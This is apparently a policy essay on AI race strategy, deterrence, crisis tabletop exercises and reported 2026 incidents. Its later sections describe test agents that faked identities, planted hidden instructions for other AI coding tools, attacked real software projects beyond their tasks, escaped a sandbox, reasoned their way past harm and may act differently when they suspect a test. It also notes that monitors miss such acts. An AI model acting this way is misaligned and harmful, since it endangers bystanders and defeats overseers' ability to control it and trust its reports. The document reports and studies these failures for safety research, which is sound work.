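Deterrence works by influencing choices, but no government chooses to lose control of its AI. A government that wants to dominate its rivals can weigh the benefits of dominance against the threat of sabotage. But if its engineers assure it that the system is safe, it doesn't see loss of control as a risk it needs to avoid.

In the earlier illustration of MAIM, sabotage stops a project 60% of the time, and a state that is certain of keeping control expects to gain 40 by racing alone. If it is wrong, and a project that escapes sabotage has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe with a payoff of −600 for the state, its true average payoff is −16. The state races because it has misjudged the danger, and the threat of sabotage does not correct that mistake.

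MAIM could still prevent some accidents indirectly. A state that gives up fully automated AI research for fear of sabotage also avoids the accidents such research might cause, even if it never believed they could happen. This protection extends only to projects that rivals recognise as threatening. A lab might still lose control of a system while doing research just short of the red line, or a smaller country might lose control of one that no great power was monitoring.

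Wildeford and Delaney note that nuclear weapons are inert and very unlikely to launch themselves. A state can keep them ready for decades without using them, which is what nuclear deterrence requires. An advanced AI system might act on its own, so a state that develops AI up to the red line and waits there is already taking a risk. False alarms have endangered the nuclear standoff too, but that danger came from people misreading signals, not from the weapons themselves.

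Sabotage also has to happen before a system copies itself to other computers, because after that, destroying the data centre where it began is useless. Tampering with a rival's training run to weaken the model might instead damage its safeguards, which could cause the loss of control that the attack was meant to prevent. Harris and Harris similarly feared that planted flaws could set off dangerous behaviour.

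### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would replace threats of sabotage with a strategy of "Resilient Equilibrium". It rests on a different forecast, that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for instance, may be too complex for a more intelligent machine to master quickly, and factories would need years to turn discoveries into products. No country would then suddenly gain total power over another, and its rivals would not reach a point where they had to attack or submit.

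The strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, including signs of misuse and loss of control. It would keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry harder to damage, through better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, disaster recovery, and work on alignment and control.

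The plan contradicts MAIM on whether data centres should remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend them. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear deterrence was stable when each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, not because each side kept threatening to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller draw a similar lesson from the Cold War in their proposal for riding out the arrival of AGI.

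Mazarr proposes promises not to attack, but admits they would be hard to enforce because the two countries trust each other so little. The proposal depends more on Mazarr's forecast that leaders will see AI progress as gradual and stay calm, though Mazarr concedes that a single clear threshold could change how they react. If AI research suddenly began to accelerate itself, a promise not to attack would protect whichever country was ahead, and its rival would have a strong reason to break it. So far, neither government seems to expect a sudden shift in power.

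Resilience suits the accidents that Mazarr considers most likely, which are separate incidents that a well-prepared country could survive. It is a good defence against what Stix and colleagues call bounded loss of control, but it offers little protection against an escape that nobody can reverse. A hidden, well-defended data centre would also be harder for outsiders to shut down if its owners lost control of the AI inside.

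## Crisis exercises with officials and analysts

A threat of sabotage works only if leaders respond to it, and no leader has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of superintelligence. Researchers can study that decision through tabletop exercises, in which officials and analysts play the leaders, talk through an imaginary crisis and recommend what to do. A game model starts from fixed numbers for what each side wants, but participants in an exercise have to work that out as they go, so researchers can see which facts change their advice.

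The self-defeat claim depends partly on whether people become more cautious when they hear that an AI system might escape control, or only when they hear that one already has.

### How RAND's exercises work

RAND's "Day After AGI" series uses a much older format. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that researchers first used "The Day After" to study nuclear proliferation. In 1995 they ran a version about information warfare six times in five months, with a scenario about a conflict between Iran and the United States.

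In the AGI version, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players defend the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate the person who holds it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

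An expert briefs the group on a crisis, and participants discuss the options their imaginary staffs have prepared and decide what to recommend. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they advise again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first recommendations. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Afterwards, RAND analysts review the notes to identify the judgments that most shaped the discussion and the capabilities and written plans participants wished they had.

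By autumn 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the team. That comes to about 13 people a session. Girven says the goal is to prepare for crises, not to predict them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) bases the series on the view that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that American policy will probably develop through crises rather than through rules made in advance. The organisers therefore mostly ask how a government should handle a disaster, and say less about whether it would have taken the steps that might have prevented one.

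### Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

A week later in the scenario, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to act on their own, for example by taking over factories. Their motives are unknown and they do not communicate. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, so the scenario lies towards the severe end of the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed.

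All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If China was to blame, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were to blame, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation.

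Once the agents' role was confirmed, participants in every group said international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted the two governments to set up a back channel on rogue AI in advance for use in a crisis.

This exercise shows more clearly than any other that a loss of control can change how people treat a rival. The game models would predict roughly the same result, because once the agents escape, neither country has anything left to win by racing and both face the same danger. It is still useful to know that people reason this way under pressure, since they might have blamed China anyway.

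But participants also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. In every group, at least some argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI, and they wanted a plan to keep research going during the attack. They considered counterattacks on the agents that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list do not include a halt to the development of more capable AI. The list is not exhaustive, and participants had more urgent concerns during the attack, but wanting China's help against an escaped system does not imply a willingness to agree with China not to build another.

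The first turn is more worrying than the second. Participants said that if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards a more aggressive response. A real committee might therefore begin to mobilise against China in the days before anyone knew that an AI was to blame, antagonising a country whose help it would soon need. Participants recognised this problem and asked for faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

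The organisers also made the mystery easier to solve than it might be in reality. Participants received a confirmed answer after a week, and it was a clear-cut one. In a harder case, the agents might have escaped from a Chinese military laboratory, or Chinese hackers might have released them and then lost control. Participants wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, but they did not have to decide whether a country that had carelessly let such a system loose was an enemy or a partner.

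### Who was in the room

Smith and colleagues break down the participants by background:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

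About two-thirds of the people playing cabinet members were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and nine junior analysts. But the main finding does not rest on the analysts alone, because the fourth group, which consisted entirely of current and former officials, also wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI.

The finding comes from only four groups. Even if only half of all such groups would favour cooperation, four picked at random would all favour it one time in 16. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people who had shown an interest in the subject or whom other invitees recommended, so the groups were not a random sample. A real president's advisers might include several who had never thought about rogue AI and did not believe the briefing. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario and the options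 slightly between sessions.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a scenario that RAND ran six times. No disaster has happened yet in this scenario, unlike in Robot Insurgency, where it has already happened by the time anyone knows what it is. American intelligence agencies learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

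Participants disagreed about how to respond, depending on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought it would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by shortening its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

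This is the best evidence from any of the exercises on whether the prospect of losing control restrains people beforehand. The prospect apparently restrains those who already take it seriously. Participants probably arrived with their views on the danger, so the split may reflect whom RAND invited as much as how persuasive the warning was. The split also doesn't show how large each group would be in an actual Principals Committee, where a few dismissive members could prevail.

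The pattern also fits people simply weighing the gains and losses from haste. Those who put a high value on finishing first wanted to hurry, while those who thought losing control would be very bad did not.

When participants discussed what was holding AI companies back, they often recommended more capital and looser energy regulation, and saw a chance to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. These measures resemble the congressional commission's program, and a government could adopt them without anyone deciding that the danger was acceptable.

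However, participants questioned what they heard and wanted the government to be able to check whether China's timetable was realistic, whether the company really had AGI, and whether the first to build it would gain anything lasting. The commission had called for a crash program without answering the last question.

But the organisers decided in advance that China was racing, a premise that Chan and Rendall and colleagues doubt. Participants who have just heard about a $200 billion program will discuss how to respond to a race, and have little room to ask whether there is one. The six runs therefore provide little evidence of how officials would behave if China's intentions were unclear, as they are now.

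Everyone in these sessions plays the American side, so the sessions cannot show how China would respond to an offer of entente or a threat. RAND's two-player game, Breakwater, at least leaves room for a live opponent. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran in July 2026, members of two House committees played Washington during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. RAND's scenarios had neither sitting politicians nor an adversary that could respond. But the crisis in *Red Kraken* involved a state attacker, not an escaped AI, and an agent trained on past operations would also be a doubtful guide to how Beijing would react to an unprecedented event.

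### Playing the race from the start

Intelligence Rising, an older game, lets players create the danger themselves. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The game's inventors wanted to explore how AI might develop and to make people aware of the catastrophic risks.

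Teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team can take two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or blockading Taiwan, and it divides its research effort between making AI more capable and making it safer. It may keep its choices secret. Each team has its own victory conditions, but all can lose together. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, which is roughly AGI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to give everyone a bad ending.

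Players therefore know from the start that racing could end in disaster. Most groups also knew a good deal about AI. At least 39 of the 43 included people working or training in AI development or governance. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk.

The players raced even though they were more aware of the danger than most people, which suggests that awareness alone is not enough to make people hold back. Companies told governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources cheated.

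There are reasons to discount this. No lives are at risk in a game, and players given victory conditions will try to win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies would pull ahead unless governments acted early, so the companies' lead in play was partly a result of the design. The three facilitators helped invent the game, ruled on what happened in it, and later pooled their recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

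The secret cheating is harder to explain away, because players themselves chose to break their agreements. The facilitators made cheating harder when teams put more effort into verification, so the games support the common view that an agreement needs inspections. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and adopted treaties with strict verification. Even then, the facilitators usually rolled dice to decide whether the technology was safe.

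In quite a few of the games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do in their account of MAIM. The risk of attack had evidently not deterred the leader. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) notes that the game's developers have become more worried about these attacks. Players representing China were more inclined to attack when two American companies were racing each other and skimping on safety. Fear of an unsafe system may therefore lead a rival to use force, even if the same fear would make it more careful with its own system.

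Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the players on the Chinese team steadier than those on the American team, whose policy could change with each election. This finding reflects how the participants played, and most of them attended sessions in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or the United States. None of the in-person games took place in China.

After years of watching the game, the facilitators became more willing to accept an outcome in which China "wins", provided that an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such guarantees, for democracies and non-democracies alike, as critical to a good result. This position is close to the entente that the more worried participants in Two Moonshots recommended, though the facilitators reached it over dozens of games rather than in two hours.

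### Officials outside the United States and China

The group that went furthest towards restraint met in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the one-day workshop, held on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI stalled, and in another, progress stopped just short of AGI. In the other three, somebody built superintelligence, which led to several systems under human control, a single controlled system, or one or more systems that nobody could control.

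Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume that whoever controls a superintelligence is effectively omnipotent over everyone who doesn't, which is an extreme form of the claim of decisive advantage. They also think reliable control is unlikely by 2030. Participants raised several recommendations, including preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. They also suggested agreed protocols for sabotage and retaliation, an idea borrowed from MAIM.

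In this workshop, the prospect of losing control was enough to produce support for restraint, without any disaster. But Canada has much less to lose from restraint than the United States does, because a country with little chance of finishing first gives up almost nothing by asking everyone to stop. The participants also had all day, faced no fictional rival that was catching up, and had read a background paper prepared for the event. Cass-Beggs runs a CIGI initiative that promotes international governance of AI risks. The final report does not necessarily represent every participant's view.

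*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes "Day After" exercises that RAND's European arm and two partners ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. This was misuse rather than loss of control, but it was complicated by the fact that the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

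Ministers could not have acted against the company without admitting their own failure and damaging a strategic asset. They also could not assess the model independently, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Both problems would be worse for a government that had staked its security on a national superintelligence project. Its officials might fear losing control and still hesitate to stop, because the people who could best warn them would also lose the most from a halt.

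### Before and after a loss of control

Put side by side, the exercises suggest that people turn to cooperation after control has been lost and disagree about it beforehand.

| Exercise | What players know about loss of control | What they know about China | What they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, first turn | It may have caused the attack | It may have caused the attack | Depends on who is to blame |
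| Robot Insurgency, second turn | It has happened | It faces the same agents | Cooperation with China |
| Two Moonshots | It might happen | It has started a crash program | Speed or entente, depending on their beliefs |
| Intelligence Rising | It might happen | It is one of the competitors | Mostly racing, with few agreements |

The second and third rows differ in two ways. Players in Robot Insurgency learn that control has been lost and that China did not attack them. Players in Two Moonshots have no accident to respond to and have just heard that China is making a bid for AGI. The accident may make people cooperative, or they may cooperate with China whenever it stops looking like the threat. The exercises cannot distinguish between these explanations because RAND did not run a comparison group that differed in only one respect.

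Organisers could do so fairly cheaply by giving every group the same Chinese program and telling half of them, chosen at random, that an AI system had recently escaped from a laboratory and that engineers had caught it in time. If those groups asked for an agreement more often, the warning would have changed their advice while a disaster could still be prevented. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving participants a quick way to identify the attacker, and to look for trends across scenarios. Those runs should show which capabilities help in a crisis, but not whether a near miss would persuade anyone to slow down.

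A later exercise in the series gives some reason to doubt that it would. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 people about a pandemic caused by a virus that someone had designed with AI and accidentally released. Participants still debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and their first priority was better disease surveillance. Officials who train for emergencies may favor emergency measures because they are used to asking what would help them cope next time, and because limiting the technology itself is a much larger political decision.

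The public might press for such a limit. Participants in two of the Robot Insurgency sessions discussed the public mainly as people to inform, calm and perhaps enlist, and could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. AI companies seem to expect the public to be harder to manage. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading labs have been holding their own war games, evidently to prepare for a political revolt against their products.

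## What tests and incidents show about control

RAND told the players in its exercise to assume that AI agents had escaped. Until the summer of 2026, the case that real systems might act against people's wishes rested mainly on theory, forecasts and laboratory demonstrations. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real organisations unconnected to the tests.

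### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, and they shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

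The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to a few trusted partners. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software in the hope that the real target will install it. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code, and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When someone publicly questioned the submission, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

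The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. In total, it counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

The institute had made this behaviour easier. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents that had all the instructions they needed also overstepped.

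No agent broke out of the test environment. The International AI Safety Report lists three conditions for loss of control: ability, tendency and setting. The testers supplied the setting and the model showed something like the tendency, but it lacked the ability, since one careful maintainer was enough to stop it. This was at most a deviation on the severity scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. However, the institute warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

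The institute also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", even though no rival was pressing it to hurry. A government trying to beat China to superintelligence would have even less time for such reviews. The episode therefore gives some support to the view that haste makes loss of control more likely, though it doesn't show how much more likely.

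### Mistake or disregard

During the July attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas" who belonged to the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the lesson is mostly about test design, but the problem is much worse if the model would have attacked even without that mistake.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute tried to find out by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed the misleading wording about personas, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Another AI system simulated the internet, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

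With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But when researchers asked it directly, in separate runs, whether attacking would harm a real person, it answered yes more often than not with only about four statements in place. Five of the six other models they compared also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. For some of these models, the gap between answers and actions was smaller when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

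When the summary also contained a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is still a poor record for a system that people expect to obey, but it suggests that the model responded far more to a prohibition than to facts about its victim, and it had no such prohibition in July.

Anthropic ran its own replays and got similar results. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), the model stopped on its own in 2% of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% when researchers added evidence that the targets were real.

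Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. For instance, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers have such files. It also took dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, although the model came out in June 2026. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

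The replays don't quite show that Mythos 5 knew it was harming someone and went ahead. The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, and the model's written reasoning may have justified what it was already doing instead of causing it. The maintainer in the replays was also simulated, so a model that said so was correct. The researchers dropped OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it noticed this too often. They think Mythos 5 noticed rarely enough for the main findings to stand, which seems reasonable given how consistent the attacks were.

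Anthropic's account became more critical as the company learned more. Its August statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), focused on the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

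### Whether newer models are safer

To see how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models several times on each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
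|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did far better. This is the best evidence that developers can correct such behaviour, and Anthropic apparently did so within months. As the last column shows, GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it ran into difficulties, so its score of zero is little evidence of what a more capable version would do. OpenAI's next two models in the table were more capable and attacked more often.

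Some of the improvement may also come from the newer Claude models suspecting that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from this awareness and how much from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

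The results also depend heavily on the test. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of the institute's new exercises, yet it often continued the attack in replays of the July incident. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. One possible explanation is that a model is less likely to start an attack than to continue one. If so, good behaviour at the start of a task is only weak evidence of good behaviour later in the task.

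Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but that doesn't rule out a low attack rate. A model that attacked 1% of the time would still get through 300 independent runs without an attack about one time in 20. Given a million similar tasks, it would attack about 10,000 times.

### Other incidents of 2026

A week before the British incident, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a more direct failure of containment because the models got through a barrier, whereas the British test had left internet access open.

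The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and later a fourth. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up error had connected it to the internet. These cases are easier to excuse than the British one, because people had given the model the false information.

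The search also produced the best evidence that such incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of about 481 million transcripts from the company's tests, training and internal work. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

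Mythos 5 probably had no chance to attack anyone in most of the 481 million transcripts, so finding only four incidents is less reassuring than it sounds. When the model was given a hard hacking task, an open connection and no filters, it overstepped in about one run in five. A search of this kind might also miss some incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues say that Anthropic's transcript monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the four incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Anthropic's first search also missed the fourth incident, though that was because it had overlooked a set of transcripts.

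### Oversight is becoming harder

Since alignment is unreliable, developers also depend on oversight, which means watching what agents do and working out afterwards what went wrong. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026, after interviewing 25 experts, the institute warned that more capable systems might be harder to oversee this way. It then began to measure the properties of new models that make oversight possible.

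In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In research at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) similarly expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide to what models are doing as developers build more intelligent ones, though the measures behind this forecast are imperfect (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

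Järviniemi and colleagues could investigate the July incident only because they could read the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote out. If a later model does something similar and its reasoning reveals less, investigators may not be able to tell whether it made a mistake or disregarded the harm. A drop in reported incidents would then be hard to interpret, because models might have improved or monitors might have missed more.

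### What insiders and experts believe

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models have been hard to contain or control. Some of the employees think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

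Outsiders can't check how representative these employees are, and the same is true of the people Gladstone interviewed. But Gladstone's sources were mostly forecasting, while these employees are describing existing models, and neither company's response amounts to a denial.

Anthropic's point about internal use matters to governments because a secret national project would also keep its models inside. The company had already begun to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving agents based on the earlier Mythos Preview wider access inside the company. Nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview had involved versions that were never released to the public.

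The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, found that expert opinions on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. The summer's incidents are consistent with that judgment. They fit less well with the view that models trained to behave well will not act against bystanders unless someone asks them to.

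### From these models to superintelligence

The July incident is good evidence for one part of the argument Harris and colleagues made in 2024, that a capable system will find strategies its developers never thought of. Mythos 5 deceived people because its assigned task was hard and deception looked useful. It had no apparent hostility towards the maintainer.

There is much less evidence that such systems would seek power or resist being switched off. The agents in the British test did not attack the institute's own systems, and staff ended all the runs without difficulty. A system can persist with a task without seeking to survive, so the events of 2026 are consistent with the view that superintelligent systems would remain tools, if sometimes reckless ones.

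Greater intelligence could reduce or increase the risk. A more capable model should be better at recognising that a maintainer is real and that its employers would not want an attack. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than weaker Claude models did, so capability alone did not improve its judgment. Greater capability also removes practical obstacles, which were the main restraint on Mythos 5.

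Successes with present models are probably a weaker guide to superintelligence than failures are. In July, people succeeded because a programmer could recognise bad code and security staff could recognise odd traffic. A superintelligence would by definition be better at nearly all such tasks than the people checking it, so a safeguard that depends on their noticing may stop working. If a weaker system fails, developers still have to solve that problem for the stronger one. It may be easy to solve, and the later Claude models give some reason to hope so.

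### What improvement would look like

A falling rate of bad behaviour does not by itself show that control is improving fast enough, because people are also giving AI agents more work and more power. Suppose that agents take on ten times as many unsupervised tasks, and that each failure can do three times as much damage. The failure rate would then have to fall to a thirtieth of its old level to keep the expected harm from growing. Whether the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would be enough in this example depends on the test. The rate fell 200-fold on the institute's exercises, which would be more than enough, but less than threefold in Anthropic's simulations, which would be far too little.

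Pre-release assessments that find a model low-risk would deserve more confidence if they also identified the models that later cause trouble. In Mythos 5's system card, published in June 2026, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and its overall alignment risk as low. The institute later found attempted attacks in 60% of Mythos 5's runs and 8% of Opus 4.8's. The assessment plainly missed something, although the real difference may be smaller because Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before the end.

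Developers would also need to show that a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of testing influenced Mythos 5.2's behavior in 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's audit, up from 32% for Opus 5, by the company's own measurements. Anthropic says little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse. Until it does, a good result might reflect either a safer model or one better at spotting tests.

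Monitors need testing too, which researchers can do by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts and counting how many a monitor finds. If a monitor kept finding nearly all of them as models became more capable, that would be direct evidence against the trend Taylor and colleagues report. To repeat such checks, outsiders would need access to the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and they may not get it. eWeek reports that Anthropic withheld its then-latest Claude model from the British institute's pre-release testing.

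None of this would be enough for a system whose escape nobody could reverse. Developers can learn from a present model's failure and correct the next version, as Anthropic seems to have done after July. The calculation above also assumes that a low enough rate of failure is tolerable, but with a superintelligence one failure could be too many. Developers would therefore need a reason to expect success on the first attempt. Test results from weaker models can't provide that reason without a theory of why the same methods would still work on a superintelligence.

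## How strategists now judge the race

Governments and their advisers cannot wait for a theory of how to control a superintelligence before deciding how fast to build one. Since 2025, advisers have published many strategies and answered a few surveys. Most now mention loss of control, but fewer have changed their advice because of it. Many of those who oppose a race do so because they doubt the benefits of winning.

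### RAND's case for keeping options open

The most ambitious of the strategies is RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, published in September 2026. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 473* that RAND concludes too much about the next phase of AI is unknown for anyone to pick the best strategy. RAND therefore recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its choices open, an approach it calls "Freedom of Action". The strategy's stated purpose reflects both of the conflicting claims about superintelligence, since it aims to secure American advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency".

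RAND describes seven strategies that the United States might eventually need, in three families.

| Family | Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Dominance | Lead the development of AI and suppress everyone else's |
| Coexistence | Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China, with pooled computing power and monitoring |
| Coexistence | Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent testing and the ability to recover from incidents |
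| Denial | Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds |
| Denial | Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work above set thresholds, and prevent or destroy foreign programs |
| Denial | Continuity of Society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements once every other strategy has failed |
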